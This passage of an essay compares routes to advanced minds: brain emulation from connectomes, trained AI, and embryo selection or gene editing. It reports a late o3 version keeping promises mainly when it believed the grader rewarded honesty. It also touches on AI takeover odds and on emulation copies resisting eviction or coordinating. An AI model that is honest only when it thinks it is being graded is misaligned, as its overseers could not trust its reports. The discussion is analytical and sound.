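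Other work in 2026 extended the maps beyond the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in Nature in June, in which much of the control of behaviour lies in local circuits around the fly's body. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that a copy would need only the brain and some parts of the body, and this result suggests that those parts are larger than they seemed. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the largest brain map so far. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* explains that the map covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in it at about 166,000.

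The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex published in 2025 contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Researchers had recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was alive, so they can compare wiring with activity. By early 2025, people had checked the tracing of only about 1,700 neurons. The first release of the human sample included 104 checked cells out of about 16,000.

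Between the worm map of 1986 and the fly map of 2024, the largest mapped brain doubled in size about every 4.3 years. Reaching a human brain would take 19 more doublings, or until about 2106 at that pace. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. Mapping a human brain by 2064 would require the doubling time to fall to about two years. However, this trend is based on only two maps, and automation is improving quickly. One recent AI system reportedly let people check 84 times as much tracing in the same time.

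### Trained networks do the tracing

A species that had never trained a network could perhaps map an insect's brain, but it could hardly map its own. In an early reconstruction of part of the fly brain, tracing a neuron by hand took 11.2 hours on average. At that rate, tracing the whole fly brain would have taken about 780 person-years. The project that mapped it took 33, because trained networks traced the neurons first and people corrected the results. Tracing a human brain by hand would take about 480 million person-years, even if its neurons were as simple as a fly's.

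This is a limited kind of dependence on opaque systems. Like a program that only searches for proofs, a tracing network doesn't need goals or general ability, and people can check its output against the images.

The dependence grows when trained networks also supply what the images do not show. In Shiu's fly model, a trained network's predictions determined which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. If networks fill in thousands of other missing settings, the result will be partly a copy and partly a learned system. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan that goes further, training a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model might predict the brain's activity very well without going through the same steps, which would make it more like the diary model.

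The need for trained networks also affects whether a species would first copy a brain or train a general AI system. Google researchers published one of the main methods for tracing neurons in 2018, the same year OpenAI released GPT-1. A species that can trace neurons automatically already has most of what it needs to start training more general systems.

### The dispute over which comes first

Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that emulations could come before other human-level AI. He compares emulation to moving old software onto a new machine, which takes far less insight than writing it again. Progress towards writing a mind also seemed slow. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

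In 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson used emulations as his main example and expected many competing firms to develop them, with the benefits spreading through the economy. Carl Shulman mostly accepted emulations for the sake of argument, but argued that the first successful team could copy its best engineers, run the copies at high speed and have them improve the emulation software, so a small lead could quickly become a huge one. He also asked why copies that could no longer pay for their computers would let anyone evict them. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive before emulations, through a program that improved its own design.

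Trained systems came before copied brains. Hanson was right that building a mind by hand is slow and that people could copy one without understanding it. But people can also train a system without understanding it. His argument is much weaker against training because it compares copying a mind with writing one, and training does neither.

Training also earns money sooner. People can sell a small language model even though it is less useful than a large one, whereas a partial map of a brain is useful mainly to researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. So humans trained AI before they could copy a brain partly because of where the money went, and a species more troubled by death might spend it differently. Sandberg and Bostrom list backup copies of people, or "digital immortality", among the reasons to develop brain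 emulation.

### Brains that are easier to copy

A different biology could make brain emulation possible sooner, most simply if the brain were smaller. Crows make tools, and their brains are about a hundredth the size of a human's, so a technological species might need much less brain tissue than humans have. A thousand microscopes could photograph a crow-sized brain in about two years, compared with 190 years for a human brain.

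Simpler signalling might help even more. If neurons communicated only through visible connections, and the size of each connection showed its strength, a wiring map would be close to a working copy. Small brains do not necessarily work this way. The worm has about as many kinds of signalling peptide as neurons. Evolution tends to use whatever chemistry is available, so a large brain that uses only electrical signals may be unusual.

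Copying a brain requires recordings of living brains as well as maps of dead ones, and transparent tissue makes the recordings easier. Young zebrafish are transparent and breathe through their skin, so researchers can hold them still and record about 80% of their neurons, though too slowly to catch every impulse. A fly's brain is about as small, but it contains air-filled tubes that scatter the light microscopes use. In a mouse, microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. A species whose adults were transparent could study its own brains far more easily than humans can.

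Copying a brain would also be easier if all members of the species had nearly the same wiring. Researchers made the first map of a worm's wiring by combining images of several worms, which would not work for humans. But a species built like an octopus, with most of its neurons in its arms, would have to scan nearly its whole body.

With any of these changes, emulation would still need cheap computing, which also makes training possible. Easier biology would therefore have to speed up emulation a great deal for it to arrive before trained AI, unless the species had a reason to avoid training general systems or had little material to train them on.

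### Starting with a known person

A copied brain is as opaque as the original. Its makers could record every neuron in it, which nobody can do with a living person, and still be unable to read its plans. But they have to choose a person instead of specifying a goal, so they know whom they copied. If they choose a nurse who has been honest for forty years, including when nobody could check, an accurate copy would start with her values and her reasons for them. The goal-learning problem hardly arises, because the copy's goals don't come from a search for a goal that fits some training.

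They could also test the copy in ways that are impossible with a person, by repeatedly starting it from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier tests, and putting it in different situations. If the copy has experiences, though, this could be a terrible way to treat someone, and correct behaviour would not show whether it has them. A person's forty years of nursing would also reveal little about how they would use power over millions of people.

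Editing the copy could destroy this advantage. An employer might want a copy that never gets tired or resents its work. Nobody would understand the brain well enough to predict the effects of such a change, so engineers would try many changes and keep the ones that scored well. This is another form of search, and it carries the same risk of changing something that isn't scored. A scan could also alter the brain by accident. If it missed the chemistry behind affection, it might preserve the nurse's medical knowledge but lose her concern for patients.

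Copying one person in bulk makes any mistake in choosing that person much more serious. Suppose one respected person in a hundred would abuse great power. Among copies of a million different people, about 10,000 would abuse it, and the other 990,000 could try to stop them. With a million copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that none would and a 1% chance that all would. Shulman later argued that copies of the same person might cooperate closely enough to act like a single organism.

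Owners would also make more copies of whichever version worked hardest. If a version that cared less about its family did 5% more work, and its numbers grew 5% faster in each round of copying, it would go from one copy in a thousand to about 95% of them in 200 rounds, even if nobody intended the change.

Even an unedited copy of a person its makers know well can become unfamiliar to them if it runs fast enough. A copy that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would live through about 19 years between weekly meetings with its makers. After a year it would be a thousand years older, and nobody knows what a person is like at that age. Early copies would probably run slowly, which would give their makers some time to get to know them.

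A species might also never manage to copy a particular person. In Sandberg and Bostrom's list of milestones, an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning ability comes before one recognisable as a particular individual. The earlier kind could be a very capable mind without any known person's memories or values.

Even less complete knowledge may be enough to build something new. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained the settings they did not know until the model could detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved much like the real ones. Engineers could try the same method with other circuits and tasks, including tasks flies don't perform. Sandberg and Bostrom counted AI based on such partial results among the benefits of emulation research. By 2014 Bostrom was warning that the research might lead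 to brain-inspired AI before emulations.

In a 2016 Nautilus article, the philosopher Susan Schneider suggested that some of the first superintelligent AIs, including alien ones, could be roughly modelled on biological brains. People might then be able to understand the AIs' structure in outline, and the AIs might keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction. She added that they could soon improve themselves beyond recognition. Her example of a rough model is deep learning. She may well be right that many species would build AIs that resemble brains in that loose sense, but the resemblance does not give an AI the values of the species whose brain it resembles. The late version of o3 also had a network of artificial neurons, and it kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

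## Improving the species itself

A species that wants cleverer minds with its own values could start with its own children. Selective breeding has greatly changed other animals. In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith, the pseudonymous co-founder of a gene-editing company, notes that farm chickens weigh about 40 standard deviations more than their wild ancestors. (In a bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Most of this change came from combining existing gene variants for size in the same birds, and new mutations contributed little. The chickens are not very healthy, because breeders cared about health only where it affected output.

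The usual measure of intelligence is IQ, a test score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. People who want to raise it mostly propose choosing embryos, editing genes or connecting brains to computers.

### One embryo out of ten

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA, and add up the small effects of thousands of gene variants. The total is a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as IQ. The clinic can then implant the embryo with the best score.

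Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

$$\text{gain} = e_n \times \sigma$$

where $e_n$ is the expected best of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ is the spread of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos. For ten embryos $e_n$ is 1.54. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that Shulman and Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points, and compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. For 100 embryos $e_n$ is 2.51 and the gain is 18.8 points.

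We would expect a spread of 7.5 IQ points if genes explained half the variation in IQ and half of that genetic variation occurred between siblings, since $15 \times \sqrt{1/4} = 7.5$. This also assumes that the score captures every relevant gene. Real scores miss many of them, and patients rarely have ten good embryos. According to Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the typical number is around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Branwen calculated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose from ten embryos would gain about 3 points. With the losses seen in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

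### How well the scores predict

Scores have improved since then, but they are easy to overrate. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* reports that existing scores could predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. About half of that predictive power came from differences between families. For example, a score might partly reflect which children grew up in richer homes. That doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos, which would all grow up in the same home.

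The strongest results come from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (Tobias Wolfram and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.45 between the company's genetic score and intelligence. In more than 4,000 pairs of siblings, the score was nearly nine tenths as predictive as it was among unrelated people, so most of its predictive power should be useful for choosing embryos. It worked less well for people of non-European ancestry.

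A comment on GeneSmith's *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* makes it possible to put this into the formula. The eventual IQ of a randomly chosen embryo has a standard deviation of 10.6 points around what the parents would expect. Knowing Herasight's score reduces this to 9.3. The spread of the scores themselves is therefore

$$\sqrt{10.6^2 - 9.3^2} \approx 5.1$$

| Offspring to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 5.1 |
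|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 28.9 | 19.6 |

So in 2026 the best score would get about two thirds of the gain in Shulman and Bostrom's model. Other estimates are a little lower. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports a simulated gain of 6 points from ten embryos, and notes that a person's test score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later. A couple may therefore not notice the difference in their own child. This matters less for a whole species, because the errors in individual tests average out over a million children, leaving the 6-point gain.

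All of these gains are predictions. Branwen dates the first baby chosen using scores for several traits to mid-2020, so no one selected this way is old enough yet to compare with other adults.

### Large broods and short generations

A species that laid thousands of eggs would have many more embryos to choose from than humans do, but choosing from 10,000 instead of ten multiplies the gain by only 2.5, from 11.5 points to 28.9. Branwen explains that the chance of the next embryo being the best so far falls from about 1 in 10 after ten draws to about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000, when any improvement is also likely to be tiny. At the price Branwen gives for 2016, roughly $200 per embryo, reading DNA from 10,000 embryos would also have cost about $2 million.

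A wider spread would help more, because the gain is proportional to it. If siblings in some species differed three times as much as human siblings do, choosing from ten would gain more than choosing from 10,000 human embryos. (IQ points describe humans, so for another species these figures are only a way of comparing sizes.)

Generation time matters most. Ten rounds of selection take 250 years if each generation takes 25 years, but ten years if each takes one. Humans took about eighty years to get from their first computers to capable AI, which is long enough for three human generations or eighty generations of a species that breeds at age one.

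Such a species might not even need to read DNA. It could raise its young, test them, and let only the best performers breed, as farmers did with animals long before anyone knew about genes. It could have bred itself for intelligence this way before it built a computer. Humans could have done this too, but a human generation takes 25 years, so any programme would have had to outlast the people who started it.

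Large brains usually take a long time to grow and fill with knowledge, so a species that can breed at age one and also build computers may be rare. It would need to become fertile long before its mind matured, and it would then have to choose parents by their DNA or by tests of the very young.

How a species mates also affects how quickly a gain spreads. If a person who gained 11.5 points has children with someone from an unselected family, the children inherit only about half the gain on average. In a species where one queen lays all the eggs for a colony, choosing a new queen and her mate changes everyone in the next generation.

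### Why ten rounds do not give ten times the gain

Humans may be able to shorten their generations artificially. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory picks the best embryos, turns their cells into eggs and sperm, combines these into new embryos, and repeats. Shulman and Bostrom expected each round to take six months or less. Ten rounds would then take at most five years, and the resulting child would need about twenty more to grow up. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody can yet do reliably.

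Ten rounds at 11.5 points each would seem to add 115 points. One reason they would not is that selection uses up the variation it depends on. Once both parents carry two copies of a helpful variant, all their embryos have it, and it no longer gives anyone a reason to prefer one embryo to another. If the spread shrank by 10% each round, the total would be

$$11.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{0.1} \approx 75$$

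points. Embryos descended from a few donors would also become inbred, which brings harmful variants together. Starting with many donors helps, but the children are then less closely related to the people raising them. Choosing too strictly in the early rounds can also lose useful variants by accident.

The scores could become less accurate. A score is a much longer version of the taxi-fare formula, with a number for each of thousands of variants, and researchers fit it to data from people who already exist. Many of these variants predict intelligence only because they tend to be inherited along with a nearby variant that affects it, and each round of mixing can separate the two.

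Even variants that help individually may not help in large numbers. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* compares genes to settings that are slightly off in most people. Suppose the average person has slightly too little of some brain chemical, and 50 variants each raise it a little. Each variant looks beneficial alone, but someone with all 50 could have far too much of the chemical. GeneSmith replies that most known gene effects add up, which is well supported within the normal human range. The chickens suggest that selection can go far beyond a species' normal range, but getting heavier probably requires less coordination among an animal's parts than getting smarter.

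IQ also means little that far above the average. The scale ranks people against other people, so nobody knows how well a person with a score of 175 or 215 could solve problems that no human has solved.

### Editing genes and wiring brains

Gene editing doesn't rely on chance to produce a good combination of genes. GeneSmith estimates that the best of 500 embryos would be about 12 IQ points above its parents, while 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50. A critic in the same discussion thought calculation errors inflated the editing estimate by around 50%, though GeneSmith also used a weaker predictor than the best available.

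Editing a fertilised egg allows perhaps five changes before the cells multiply too much. GeneSmith would therefore edit stem cells, check them, edit them again, and then turn them into an embryo. In 2025 the record was about ten edits in one line of cells. Sergiy Velychko developed a method for the last step that has worked in mice, but it still needed testing in monkeys. In the mice, up to 90% of embryos from one cell line led to live births. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause an effect, whereas selection needs only a good prediction. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in Paul Froelich: Uncensored's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026), said that people cannot edit genes for intelligence and are nowhere near being able to.

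Brain-computer links seem less promising. *SRG 4*, a later instalment of the reading group on *Superintelligence*, summarises Bostrom's reasons. Implants carry serious health risks, and eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of a brain quite well. A faster connection would not help much if the brain's thinking were the bottleneck. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another would probably fail, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

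Some species might not face that last difficulty. If all members of a species had nearly the same brain wiring, one individual's memories might make sense in another's brain. The species could then perhaps share what its best minds had learned without putting it into words, but sharing would not produce a mind that could think faster or better than its best member.

### Whether enhancement could come first

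Genetically enhanced humans will almost certainly not grow up before advanced AI is built. A child chosen as an embryo in 2026 will be 25 in 2051, and AI systems are already proving famous theorems. GeneSmith puts the chance that AI will have taken over the world before the first generation of "superbabies" grows up at more than 50%, and expects gene editing to be strategically important in only 10–20% of possible futures.

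People who expect AI to come first in most species similarly argue that biological enhancement is too complex, takes too long to show results, and cannot change what a species is good at. The delay is the strongest reason, because humans got cheap DNA sequencing and large trained networks within about two decades of each other, and a better network can be ready in months. The point about skills is weaker, since higher general intelligence should help with most kinds of research.

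A species that bred quickly, or whose chips stayed expensive, could still enhance itself before building AI. Soares guesses that many alien species are smarter than humans by the time they have similar technology, which would be easier to believe if some of them had made themselves smarter.

A slow-breeding species could also have time to improve itself if it deliberately held AI back. GeneSmith argues that humans have no backup plan if alignment proves too hard, and that they could create one by raising a generation of exceptionally able people to work on it. GeneSmith calls it "kind of nuts" that this is not the main plan. Yudkowsky has also pushed for genetic enhancement, though a critic in the discussion complains that others defer to him without seeing enough of his reasoning. Vesoulis (2026), in *Unnatural Selection*, reports that some technologists and investors have begun funding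 embryo companies partly in response to the dangers of AI.

The plan's weak point is that it needs competing companies and states to all stop training AI for 25 years or more, and enhancement gives them no reason to do so. A species able to organise such a halt could also use the time for other work, such as interpretability research. But GeneSmith estimated that the research needed for enhancement would cost only tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a species could fund it even if it thought a long halt unlikely.

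### Keeping the species' values

Parents who select an embryo get a child they might have had anyway. The child grows up in a family, learns the same language as everyone else, and has the usual feelings about friends, fairness and pain. This background is a much better start for alignment than any score used in training. It is also better evidence of alignment, because the species has known such minds for its whole history. One defender of enhancement in the discussion guesses that 99% of people are either kind or at least not actively harmful. Individual people also cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own brains overnight.

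Critics of enhancement reply that humans have often treated other groups and other animals terribly, particularly those they considered less intelligent. A mind with human psychology retains the desire for power and the capacity for cruelty. One critic guesses that at least 20% of Americans would support active efforts to harm people they dislike. Even if the true figure is far lower, greater ability makes each such person more dangerous.

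Selecting embryos for intelligence could also change a species' values. The Price equation applies to choosing embryos as well as to training AI. Suppose the variants that raise intelligence also tend to reduce kindness, with a correlation of −0.1 among siblings. Choosing the most intelligent of ten embryos would then raise intelligence by 1.54 sibling standard deviations and lower kindness by 0.15. If nothing else changed, ten rounds would lower kindness by 1.5. The correlation could just as well be positive, and Branwen says that the variants for intelligence tend to go with other desirable traits.

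Makers could guard against this by also selecting for kindness, but they would first have to predict it. GeneSmith says that personality depends on how genes combine much more than intelligence does, and that predicting it would take data from at least a few million people. A commenter compared this to AI, whose developers also find ability easier to produce than good values and promise to work on the values later. The comparison is limited, because an embryo chosen only for intelligence still gets its conscience from its parents.

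Concentrated power may be a more immediate danger than strange values. In 2026 Herasight charged $50,000 for its full screening, and left IQ out of a cheaper version. Gains of 6 or 8 IQ points for a few rich families would not change much. Branwen thinks choosing among hundreds of embryos made from stem cells could eventually raise a trait by 2 standard deviations, or 30 points for IQ. If 1% of children had that advantage, about 16% of them would score above 145, compared with 0.13% of other children. That 1% would make up about 54% of everyone above 145. Prices would probably fall, as they have for reading DNA, but the first generation to benefit could be running laboratories and governments before the second was born.

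### Cleverer builders, same choice

Enhanced people would still have to decide how to build AI. They might understand minds sooner and write better rules by hand, which would delay learned systems overtaking hand-built ones. But cleverer engineers would also make computing cheaper, which would hasten it. A higher IQ also would not necessarily let people explain how they recognise a cow, so they might still be unable to write rules for such tasks. *SRG 4* concludes that most routes, including enhancement, probably end in machine superintelligence.

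A commenter on that page adapted a famous argument about machines to people. In this version, the first person far cleverer than everyone else could produce even cleverer people, and so would be the last invention anyone needed, provided that the person was "docile enough to tell us how to keep them under control". Another commenter observed that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.

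Suppose, for illustration, that a species that trains AI straight away has a 40% chance of a misaligned outcome. If it enhances itself first, there is a 5% chance that the enhanced people take control for purposes nobody else intended. In the other 95% of cases, they later train AI. If their ability halves the risk of doing so, the total risk is 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%. If they are as hasty as their parents and no better at judging a system they cannot read, the total is 5% + 95% × 40% = 43%, slightly worse than without enhancement.
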